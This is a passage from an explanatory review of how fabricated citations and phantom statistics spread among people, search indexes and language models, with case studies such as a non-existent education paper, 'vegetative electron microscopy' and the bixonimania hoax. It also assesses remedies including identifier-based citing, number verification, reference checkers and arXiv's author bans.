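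People repeatedly cited things that don't exist before language models, so a long list of such citations doesn't by itself show that models amplify them. In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava published an article in Czech called "O Uplavici" ("About Dysentery"). A German journal printed an abstract without Hlava's name and catalogued the article as if its title were its author. El Louadi (2025) recounts in *Can we cite Wikipedia?* that medical authors went on citing "O. Uplavici" for 50 years, and that one index listed this nonexistent author as having a doctorate. Clifford Dobell uncovered the mistake in 1938.

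### A non-existent paper with 43 citations

The ghost reference that Tay investigated seems to be "Education Governance and Datafication", a paper often credited to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes finding the title in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. A web search then turned up the same title in a different journal, with a volume and page numbers from 2022, and with him and Piattoeva as the authors instead. The two had written together, but they had not written that paper. Williamson later told The Observer that the article had taken on a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

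Tay found the case in a post on the social network Bluesky. Google Scholar listed 43 citations for the paper, and Tay suspected that most people who saw the post blamed a chatbot. But some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Williamson and Piattoeva did publish on related subjects in 2019 and 2020, so someone could have merged two real works by mistake and others could have copied the erroneous citation.

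Tay acknowledges that the dates are weak evidence, because the citing papers came from very poor outlets. A paper dated 2019 either cited a different version from the 2022 one that Williamson found or has the wrong date. False dates do occur on Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, where *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found 1,655 records with invented journals. Their stated publication dates ranged from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of them had received their DOIs in March or April 2026. Those records were uploaded after Tay's investigation, so they can't explain the 43 citations, but they show that the stated dates on such papers are unreliable.

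In Tay's test, the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Instant) treated a page citing the fake paper as proof that the paper existed. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake by finding the Bluesky post, but rewording the prompt could reverse the answer. Dozens of papers online cited the fake paper, and very few pages exposed it.

Tay lists four ways the 43 citations could have accumulated. People could have found the Google Scholar record and cited it, or copied the reference from another paper. A model could have found the reference on a web page, or invented a similar one that Google Scholar then counted as the same work. Nobody knows how many citations came from each.

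When people copy a reference, they usually copy its details too, as they did with the misprints in physics citations. A title that keeps appearing with different journals and authors looks more like repeated invention. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, featured in Digital Humanities Now, used 137 papers to examine the Williamson and Piattoeva reference. It found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases and concluded that such references recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways.

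If so, a model could produce the fake citation without copying it. Williamson and Piattoeva are obvious author names for a paper about data and the governance of education, and the title is made up of the subject's standard keywords. A chatbot could have invented the same citation for separate users. The citation count would then overstate how far any single copy had spread, but models would have caused more of the total.

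### How an index gives a fake paper a record

Google Scholar made the fake look more real. A citation index collects documents, extracts their reference lists, tries to match each reference to a document it already holds, and counts the matches. When a reference matches nothing, Google Scholar can create a record from the reference alone, with "[CITATION]" in front of the title. Tay suspects it does this only after several documents contain the same reference. The record has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it has a citation count.

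Such records have a proper use, because many real works exist only in print or outside the scholarly web. Tay's own blog posts have such records. But Information Matters notes that many researchers assume a paper in Google Scholar must exist. Each researcher who cites a fake paper raises its citation count, which makes it more convincing to the next.

Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so chatbots usually can't read these records directly. Tay thinks the information spreads through library search systems, reference managers and academic social networks. A link beside a reference can lead to a library page where the reader can order a copy of the non-existent paper.

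Two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, don't appear to create records from unmatched references. They could still attach a fake reference to a real paper with a similar title if their matching is too loose. Google Scholar seems to have made a similar error with a paper by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that he received a notice saying a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Such an error doesn't create a separate record for the fake, but it inflates the real work's citation count and makes the fake harder to notice.

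This weakness in the index predates chatbots, since people were already citing Elsevier's made-up article by Van der Geer. Models can produce many more fakes for the index to record, but those records would help a fake spread whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Whether old errors in training text steer models

Human errors could also reach models through training. Tay doubted that old ghost references have much effect this way, because each one makes up a tiny fraction of the training text, but knew of no study that had tested this. Niimi's results are consistent with that doubt, because reliable recall started at around 90 citations, about twice as many as this fake paper had.

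The best evidence on the other side is the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised the two-column pages joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

The phrase then appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. This was probably a separate accident, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By April 2025, the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar.

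To test whether models had learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original articles to complete. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one snippet, a version of GPT-3.5 gave it 2.2 times the probability of the next most likely completion. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. The researchers think the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* adds that the researchers could trace the phrase only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

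The experiment shows that a model can retain a very rare error, which counts against Tay's doubt. But the prompt was a snippet from the page where the error occurred, which is about the strongest hint possible, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would use the phrase when someone asked for help describing a microscope. GPT-3 was also much larger than GPT-2 and may have memorized rare text better, so the difference between them doesn't establish when the phrase entered the training data.

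It is also unclear how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from a model. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist spotted the phrase in a published paper by November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov suggested that an AI model had picked it up from a badly digitised article and that other papers had then plagiarised the model's text. But most of the papers had authors from Iran, and the missing dot in Farsi would be enough to explain their error. Frequent use of the phrase in papers from countries with no connection to Farsi would be better evidence that models played a role.

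Human editors gave the phrase some authority. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper that used it, the publisher passed on the editor-in-chief's explanation that the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### An invented disease

An error can also reach a chatbot through a web search within weeks. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's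 Gemini was explaining its cause.

The hoax was easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". *Bixonimania* (2024), one of the preprints, describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". It also gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

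In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström presents the project as showing how training data shapes models. But developers usually finish training a model months before its release, so answers in April 2024 more likely came from live searches. The preprint can't have caused them, because it didn't appear until 6 May. The case therefore provides little evidence on whether rare errors in training text influence models.

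A search for a made-up word also returns almost nothing except the hoax, so the chatbots had no better page to use. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens. The headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* says that ChatGPT diagnosed thousands of people with it, but neither the interview nor Smithsonian magazine gives any such number.

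Three researchers in India also cited the preprints as real evidence in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal article made chatbots treat the disease as more real. If she is right, this is amplification in the full sense, because a published paper strengthened a false claim that models then repeated. But she gives no count of the chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared. It is also not known whether the three researchers found the preprints through a chatbot, an ordinary search or somebody else's references. The preprint server withdrew the preprint by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep" on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

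### AI-written pages in search answers

If chatbots draw on pages that other chatbots wrote, an error could circulate without a person checking it. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search tools cite such pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated, and the share was highest for questions about the environment.

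An AI-written page can be accurate, as Allaham and Diakopoulos note, and their audit doesn't show how many of these pages contained false claims. To find out whether AI search tools favour such pages, one would also need to know how many a conventional search engine returns for the same questions. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, cite their own company's estimate that AI now writes as many new articles as people do. If that estimate is right, a tool that picked pages without regard to who wrote them would cite many AI-written ones.

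Druck and Smith simulated what might happen when a model's answers become sources for its later answers. A model answered a question ten times using real web pages. The software then turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the pages with it, and had the model answer ten more times, repeating this cycle. In other versions, it replaced all the pages at once or added each article to a searchable pool alongside the originals. Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time.

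In one question, Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 for the best streamers on the video site Twitch. Its answers differed at first, with one streamer appearing in half of them, but by the fifth round all ten answers named the same people. The answers did not converge this way when the researchers added no articles by the model. Adding a single article could start the process, because models cited articles based on their own answers more often than the original pages, even after the researchers accounted for differences in quality.

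This is less alarming for phantom statistics than it sounds. Druck and Smith left out factual questions, since these should get the same answer every time. They also added no new human-written pages between rounds, though people would keep publishing them. And a collapse need not favour false claims. If each round copied earlier answers at random, a false figure that appeared in 20% of the first answers would have a 20% chance of ending up in every later answer and an 80% chance of disappearing. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different names survived each time. On average the false figure would become no more common, but if it survived, a user who asked again would see no disagreement.

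Models don't always prefer AI-written text either. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write short papers that cited up to ten works from a random selection of 30. Each round's papers were added to the collection used for later selections. By the end, the 120 original papers written by people made up 8% of the collection but received 15.6% of the citations. In Druck and Smith's simulations, the AI-written articles answered the exact question being asked, so they may have been more useful to the model.

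### When different models make the same mistake

Different models seldom invent the same reference. When Naser gave ten models the same prompts, 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced and 95.6% of those that three or more produced. Titles that one model produced repeatedly for the same prompt were also more likely to be real. The comparison between models may miss some shared inventions, because it would count two slightly different wordings of a fake title as two titles.

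Models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when they choose from a list. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. It found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong, especially between accurate models and between models from the same company. One third is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong often choose the same one too.

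The two results are consistent if different models repeat the same errors from their training text but mostly fabricate different ones. A popular myth is in every developer's training text, so several models can state it in nearly the same form. An invented title usually comes from one model on one occasion. Asking a second chatbot would therefore expose many fake references but give false reassurance about a familiar phantom statistic.

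Alemohammad and colleagues compared which real papers models and people choose to cite, not the errors they make. They showed 11 models from three companies the real titles and abstracts of 120 papers on one computer science topic, with invented authors and no citation counts. The twelve papers each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. The models also largely cited the same papers most often. The combined choices of eight experts on a subset of the same tasks showed no such concentration.

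The result suggests that replacing many authors' judgement with that of a few models would narrow what the literature cites. If a paper the models favoured contained a phantom statistic, many more authors would encounter it. However, one expert did most of the human work, and preferring certain papers isn't a mistake.

Invented people are the clearest case of models producing the same falsehood in many separate conversations. When Brzozowski and Chung asked models to make up experts, Claude Sonnet 4 used the name "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in up to 93%. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts. Real people have these names, but Brzozowski and Chung found none with the jobs and affiliations listed on the web pages. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, another name Claude often used, appear together as volcano experts on a website that was once a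 genuine resource on volcanoes. Vasquez is also listed as an author on 77 of the 1,655 backdated Zenodo records, more than any other name.

This study comes closer than the others to a comparison with text written without models. On the research network ResearchGate, papers that combined the surnames models use most often became much more common from December 2025, while combinations of similar, ordinary surnames did not. People writing without models are very unlikely to have invented the same experts. But these experts are new inventions, so their spread doesn't show that models spread old unsourced claims more widely.

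### How models could reduce a claim's circulation

In the tests of neuromyths, models accepted fewer myths than teachers when asked directly, but they often accepted a myth when a practical request was based on it. Whether teachers would hear fewer myths from chatbots than from colleagues therefore depends on how they ask.

If colleagues passed on the myth half the time, however the question was put, ChatGPT would do better than them as long as at least 40% of the questions were direct. Its error rate was 27.1% on direct questions and 65.0% on practical ones, so its overall rate with that mix would be about 50% (27.1% × 0.4 + 65.0% × 0.6). Colleagues probably also do worse on practical requests, which would make it easier for ChatGPT to do better than them. Nobody seems to know what share of teachers' questions are direct.

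Developers can also correct an error for all of a model's users at once. Claude Opus 4.7 named Elena Vasquez in only 10% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Brzozowski and Chung take the decline as evidence that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the name, although ordinary changes in training could also explain it. Debunkers of the learning pyramid have tried for more than fifty years without being able to correct it for so many people at once. However, the text that older versions wrote remains, and a later model may find it through a search.

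Published corrections can also help models recognise false claims, although most obscure statistics never get that kind of attention. The paid version of ChatGPT could recognise the fake Williamson paper because someone had exposed it on Bluesky. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page and extensive news coverage, so a search should return the hoax's history along with whatever remains of it.

### From an answer to a published page

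For a claim to circulate between models and the web, a model must repeat it, a user must publish it, and another model or person must find the new page. Researchers have tested how often models repeat myths, and Allaham and Diakopoulos have measured how often search tools cite AI-written pages. None of these studies tracks what users wrote after receiving a model's answer, or compares those users with similar people who had no chatbot.

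The fake references that audits found in print are only a partial substitute for direct evidence that models amplify unsourced claims. They show that some authors publish what models invent without checking it, but a fake reference wasn't circulating before a model invented it, so there is no earlier spread to compare with. An author who writes that people remember 10% of what they read could have got the figure from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, and the finished article usually won't show which.

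The sign of s − s₀ is currently unknown, but a fairly simple experiment could estimate the difference for one phantom statistic, the learning pyramid. Researchers could ask several hundred trainers to prepare a session on memory, give a randomly chosen half of them a chatbot, and compare how many in each half put the pyramid on a slide.

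## Proposed remedies and how well they work

Most remedies so far target non-existent references, because software can find those by looking them up. Fewer deal with misattribution or quotation errors, and hardly any deal with phantom statistics. Some remedies change how a chatbot produces an answer, some change its training or the user's prompt, and others apply when an author submits a paper.

### Letting software write the references

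The most effective way to prevent non-existent references is to stop the model from writing references at all. In a method Tay describes, every passage in a database has a unique identifier, and a search returns passages with their identifiers. Developers instruct and train the model to cite a passage by writing only its identifier. Asked about Singapore's oldest public branch library, for example, the model might write that it is in Queenstown and add "UniqueID-XXXX". An ordinary program then checks that the identifier belongs to one of the passages the search returned and, if it does, replaces it with the author, title and year from the database.

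The model can still make up an identifier, but the program will find no match and can reject the draft. The model can't make up an author or a journal, because it never writes those details. So if the database contains only real works, every reference in the finished answer will be to a real work.

The program doesn't compare the model's sentence with the passage, so it can't catch quotation errors. Suppose a search returns one paper on a drug's effect in rats and another on its effect in patients. If the model makes a claim about patients and cites the rat paper, the program accepts the citation because the identifier is valid. A phantom statistic also gets through if one of the retrieved papers repeats it. The method puts the right author's name on each cited paper, but the model can still write that Edgar Dale found the learning pyramid's percentages and cite a real paper that makes the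 same mistake.

In an informal test, Tay took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that appear to use a similar design. A checking service matched 93 of them to real works with high confidence. The other seven were also real, but their records had faults such as missing identifiers or altered titles. With no fakes among 100 references, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Tay also cites a 2024 study by Aljamaan and colleagues and a master's thesis by Preisler, both of which found essentially no invented references in the academic tools they tested.

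Chatbots that search the open web can't easily adopt this method. A program can confirm that a web page was among the search results, but the page may cite a paper that doesn't exist. Scholarly databases are safer, but Tay warns that the guarantee fails if an index such as OpenAlex starts including fake papers.

Rao and Callison-Burch applied the same principle to references a model had already written. Their tool, clibib, takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the publisher's record without using a language model. When models revised their references against these records, the share that were entirely correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revising in a separate step after the model's own search worked better than combining the two, and introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8% instead of 4.8%. The improvement may be somewhat overstated because the researchers also used clibib to build their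 answer key, though they checked the key against other databases.

### Fetching official statistics

A developer can have the model look up statistics in official data. Google's Data Commons is a public collection of statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census offices. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of connecting Data Commons to a language model.

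One version used Google's Gemma models, fine-tuned to write a plain-English question beside every statistic they produced. Software turned the question into a database query and displayed the official figure, with its source, next to the model's own. For instance, an answer about renewable energy could show the official figure for its share of world energy consumption and name the dataset it came from.

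The team tried this on 101 questions of their own. When Data Commons returned a figure, it was correct about 58% of the time, compared with 5% for the smaller model's own figures and 17% for the larger one's. That is a big improvement on two weak models, but about 42% of the official figures were still wrong or irrelevant, mostly because the database software returned a related statistic instead of the one the model had queried. Such an error may mislead readers more than an unsourced guess, because they see a United Nations dataset named beneath it.

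In the other version, software fetched whole tables and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the answer. About 99% of the figures in its answers matched the tables. Without the tables, the same model gave only 28 figures across all the questions, and 39% of those were accurate. The model was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the figures. About a quarter of its conclusions were wrong or unsupported, such as the inference that a median age of 35 indicates many young professionals and families.

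Both versions answered only a minority of questions from official data. In the version with tables, only 24% to 29% of answers contained any figures from Data Commons. In the other version, fewer than a quarter of the models' queries got a result, and 30% to 37% failed because Data Commons didn't have the data.

Google has since released software that lets AI agents query the collection directly (Shah, 2025, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*) and a free version that Google runs (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). Moscoe's announcement gives no accuracy figures. Current models can probably write much better queries than Gemma could in 2024, but they still can't retrieve data that the collection lacks.

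This remedy can replace a phantom statistic with a sourced one if an official figure exists. Official statistics don't cover how much people remember of what they read, so a query about the learning pyramid should return nothing. The user couldn't conclude from this that the pyramid is false, because so many queries about valid statistics also return nothing.

### Marking the figures that match a record

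A model can also retrieve the right figure and then write a different one. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes a check that runs just before an answer appears on screen. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, uses its figure of 5.7% for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as one example.

The retrieval software gives the model a set of records, each with an identifier, an indicator, a place, a date, a value and a unit. When the model writes a number, it is supposed to attach the identifier of its source record. A separate program compares the number with the value in that record and marks it as verified only if they match. If they don't match, the program can display a warning. A number with no identifier gets no mark, even if it is correct. Because the program adds the marks, the model can't make a number look verified by writing a tick after it.

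Whoever sets up the system decides what counts as a match. A hospital might require drug doses to be identical, while a newspaper might accept rounding. Solatorio also allows approximate figures if the text includes a word such as "about". An approximate value v then matches the recorded value v* when

|v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|),

where δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a proportional one. If δ is 0.1 percentage points and ρ is 5%, the permitted difference from 5.7% is 0.285 points. "About 5.9%" would get a mark and "about 6%" would not.

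Solatorio proves that no number can get a mark unless it matches a record under the chosen rule. The proof is sound, but the rule compares only the values, so a model could write that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7%, attach a record showing that figure for the Philippines, and get the mark. The program would miss the mistake, though a reader could find it by opening the record's details. Solatorio warns that people may mistake the mark for a guarantee that the whole statement is correct.

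The method also depends on the model attaching identifiers. If it often omits them, most of the correct numbers in an answer will be unmarked, and users may learn to ignore whether a number is marked.

Proof-Carrying Numbers therefore prevents one kind of quotation error, a number that differs from its source. Solatorio acknowledges that it doesn't establish that the source is right. The learning pyramid's percentages would normally appear without a mark, which helps readers who know what a missing mark means. But if somebody had entered the percentages in the dataset, they would get the same mark as the growth figure.

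### Training and prompts

One proposal is to teach models which training documents their knowledge came from, so that they can cite sources when answering from memory, without retrieved documents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues trained models to associate each training document's contents with a unique identifier, and then to give that identifier along with an answer. In experiments with synthetic data, the models learned to cite the right documents without becoming much worse at predicting text, and training on varied versions of the documents was important.

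This could help with misattribution and with claims that have no source. It works best when a claim appears in only one document, because then there is one right identifier. Hundreds of articles present the learning pyramid, and by this standard a model could correctly cite any of them, although none contains the evidence. But a reader who opened one could at least see that it reported no experiment. Developers would also have to keep an identifier for every document in an enormous training text, and an experiment on synthetic data can't show how well that would work.

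Changing how developers score answers could reduce fabrication. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that deducts nine points for a wrong answer when the confidence threshold is 90%. A model with a 20% chance of getting an obscure reference right would lose seven points on average by answering (0.2 − 0.8 × 9), so training with this rule would favour declining.

The rule does much less to prevent errors that a model has seen many times. If the training text has made a model 95% confident that Dale found the pyramid's percentages, answering scores an expected half a point (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), so the model should answer. Training on many such questions could lower its confidence, but only if whoever wrote the answer key knew that Dale was the wrong answer. Declining more often also doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable, as the results for Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

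Users can try to reduce false claims by changing the prompt. In Richter and colleagues' test of neuromyths, asking ChatGPT for evidence and corrections cut its error rate on practical questions by more than half. This is one of the few remedies with a measured effect on false claims that many people repeat. Telling a model not to invent references is less dependable. Grok-4 invented half of its references despite being told not to.

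A teacher who believes in learning styles has no particular reason to ask a chatbot for corrections, so developers could instead add that request to the standing instructions the chatbot receives before every conversation. But the request would then also apply to questions whose assumptions are true, and a model that kept challenging those would irritate users and could spread doubt about sound claims. A test of such an instruction would need to include questions with true assumptions as well as false ones.

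### How often a reference checker is right

Reference checkers extract the references from a manuscript and search for each one in scholarly databases. They target non-existent references but also catch some citation errors. The usefulness of their alerts depends partly on how common fake references are.

Suppose a checker catches 95% of fake references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. A publisher runs it on 100,000 references, of which 0.3% are fake, a rate close to recent estimates for arXiv and PubMed Central. The checker catches 285 of the 300 fakes. It also flags 997 of the 99,700 real references, so only 285 of its 1,282 alerts, about 22%, are correct.

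If a checker with the same accuracy looked for quotation errors, and 17% of quotations were wrong, it would find 16,150 of the 17,000 errors in 100,000 quotations. It would also flag 830 of the 83,000 sound ones, so about 95% of its alerts would be right. The share is lower for references because errors there are so rare that even a small percentage of the sound references outnumbers them.

An alert that is correct 22% of the time is still useful for choosing which references to check by hand, because checking 1,282 references takes far less work than checking 100,000. But it would be a bad basis for rejecting papers automatically, because a paper with 40 real references would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

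Existing checkers can do much worse than this. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 hand-checked references from three documents. Of the references, 33 had problems, including wrong titles, wrong identifiers and works that nobody could find.

| Checker | Problem references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
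| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, so its alerts didn't help tell them apart on this sample. The other tools did better than chance, but if they performed the same way on a collection in which 0.3% of references were fake, fewer than one in a hundred of their alerts would be correct.

The checkers would probably perform better in careful use than they did in this test. The test included only 71 sound references, and many false alarms came from errors in extracting text from PDFs or from gaps in the databases. A checker that suits its material can have a much lower false-alarm rate. In Sakai and colleagues' audit of language-technology conferences, software flagged about one paper in six, and the typical paper had 39 references. If the flags were spread at random, the software flagged about one reference in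 200, though it may not have been able to check every reference.

Tay's test of a checking service on 100 references from academic search tools is a small example of the base-rate problem. The service had a fairly low false-alarm rate of 7%, but every alert was wrong because none of the references was fake.

### Why quotation errors are harder to detect

The 95% figure for quotation errors depends on a checker far more accurate than any in the published tests covered here. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, tested four language models on citations that people had already judged. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 69% of the time.

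Researchers tested two ways of using a language model to find citation errors. In the first, they gave the model the citation, the paragraph containing it and the full text of the cited article, and it found 55 of 220 errors (25%). The second copied what a human checker does. Software picked out the citing sentence, retrieved the 50 most relevant sentences from the cited article and narrowed them to five, which the model compared with the claim. The second method found 113 errors (51%), but overall accuracy was 69% with both methods.

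Sarol and colleagues then ran the better method on 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited medical articles. It classed 34% as wrong, which they take as confirmation that quotation errors are common. The figure is weak evidence for that, because it combines real errors with false alarms. If 17% of these citations were really wrong and the checker found 51% of them, those errors would account for about 9 of the 34 percentage points. The other 25 would be false alarms, meaning that the checker flagged about 30% of the sound citations and only about a quarter of its alerts were right. The true error rate for these articles may be higher than 17%, in which case the checker did better, but that rate can't be determined from the 34% alone.

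Judging a quotation is harder than looking up a reference, partly because the checker needs the text of the source rather than just a title and an author, and many articles are behind paywalls. Even with the full text, the supporting text could be anywhere, including a table or an appendix, so a checker that finds nothing may have missed it.

A bigger problem is that people often disagree about what counts as an error. In the dataset that Sarol and colleagues used, human annotators agreed almost perfectly on which text a citation applied to, with a kappa of 0.96 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On whether the citation was accurate, kappa was only 0.31. A paper may report that a treatment "was associated with" better survival, and an author citing it may write that the treatment "improved" survival. Some readers would call that a minor error, and others would accept it.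 Because experts disagree on such cases, a model can't score very highly against one group's labels.

These models date from 2024. Newer ones are probably better at reading long articles, but they can't do much about the disagreement between human judges. Starting with major errors would make sense, because checkers seem to agree more on those. Tay mentions SemanticCite, a tool that sorts citations into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. The uncertain category is useful because it lets a checker pass hard cases to a person.

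### Rules for authors

Because checkers raise so many false alarms, conferences that use them generally have people confirm the results. ICLR (2026), a large AI conference, ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and reports that the checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose foreign titles the submitters had translated into English. At least three people looked at every submission with a flagged reference. The organisers rejected submissions with confirmed fake references without further review, and the submitters could appeal.

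Penalties for fake citations now go beyond rejection of the paper. According to LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*, authors who submit hallucinated citations to the conference (EMNLP) may also be barred from it in 2026 and 2027. EACL, the European conference on language technology, has a similar rule for 2027. The company GPTZero checks every bibliography entry, and senior members of the programme committee review those it flags. A single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and make all the authors ineligible for the conference in 2027 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions. ACL later decided that the accepted papers it had rejected over fake references had to go through the normal resubmission process.

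ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires authors to disclose their use of AI for certain tasks, such as generating data or helping with proofs. It only recommends disclosure for finding relevant literature and formatting references, the two uses most likely to produce a fake reference. Authors are still responsible for everything in the paper, and a substantial falsehood from a model breaches the conference's code of ethics.

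arXiv announced its penalty in May 2026. As FlowingData (2026) records, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output, they face a one-year ban. Hallucinated references count as such evidence, and so do comments from the chatbot left in the text. Tay notes that Dietterich announced this on the social network X and not on a formal arXiv page, and that authors returning from a ban would need to have any new paper accepted by a peer-reviewed outlet first.

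arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly more lenient version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work from them only in some cases, typically for three submissions. All the co-authors normally share the penalty if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and discipline the person responsible.

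A fake reference is not incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, since people cited non-existent works long before chatbots. Sakai and colleagues argue that a non-existent reference alone should not bring an immediate penalty, since the author may have copied it from another source. That would be careless, but the reference wouldn't show that a model was involved. ACL's rule avoids this problem because it applies whether a person or a model wrote the reference.

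Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at that scale. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools go out of date quickly as AI and its users change.

The number of papers also keeps growing. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. At the start of October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. It received 40,363 submissions in September, according to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, and 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).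 The October total might have been higher without the limit. But most researchers probably never wrote more than two papers a month, so the limit may well have little effect on the total.

It is too early to judge whether the penalties work. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before any of these rules. Their method would suit the question well, because they could compare the change in arXiv's rate of non-existent references after May 2026 with the change at a preprint server without such a penalty.

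Journals have mostly dealt with the problem after publication, if at all. Tay cites a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Some journals run automated checks on manuscripts, but Tay says these usually test the formatting and whether a DOI works. A reference to a non-existent paper passes such a test if it has no DOI.

All these rules could encourage authors to replace fake references with real papers that don't support their claims. An author who learns that a reference is fake can remove the claim, look for real support or attach a real paper on roughly the same subject. The last option is the quickest and passes every reference checker, but it turns a non-existent reference into a quotation error, which is harder for readers to notice. Reviewers would have to read the replacement source to prevent this.

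### A phantom statistic on many real pages

None of these remedies reliably catches a phantom statistic that many real publications repeat. For example, a sentence might give the learning pyramid's percentages and cite James Stice's 1987 article. A reference checker would accept the citation because the article exists, and arXiv and the conferences would have no reason to object. Even a perfect quotation checker would accept it, because the article contains the percentages. A search tool that cites by identifier can produce the same sentence and reference.

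Prompts that ask for corrections come closest to catching a phantom statistic or misattributed claim, because they can lead a model to use what it has learned from debunkings, but most obscure statistics have never been debunked.

Following each chain of citations to its end, as Puy and colleagues did for irrigation, is slow but would catch an obscure phantom statistic. Quotation checkers look only at the first citation, but a phantom statistic passes every check until the chain reaches a document with no data and no further source.

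A language model with access to enough full texts could do much of this work, but errors would accumulate. If it judged each document correctly 90% of the time, it would get a chain of four documents right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Many trails also lead to old books and trade magazines that no scholarly database covers, as the pyramid's did.

Even a thorough search can't prove that no source exists, so a checker would need to report that it found none rather than call the figure false.
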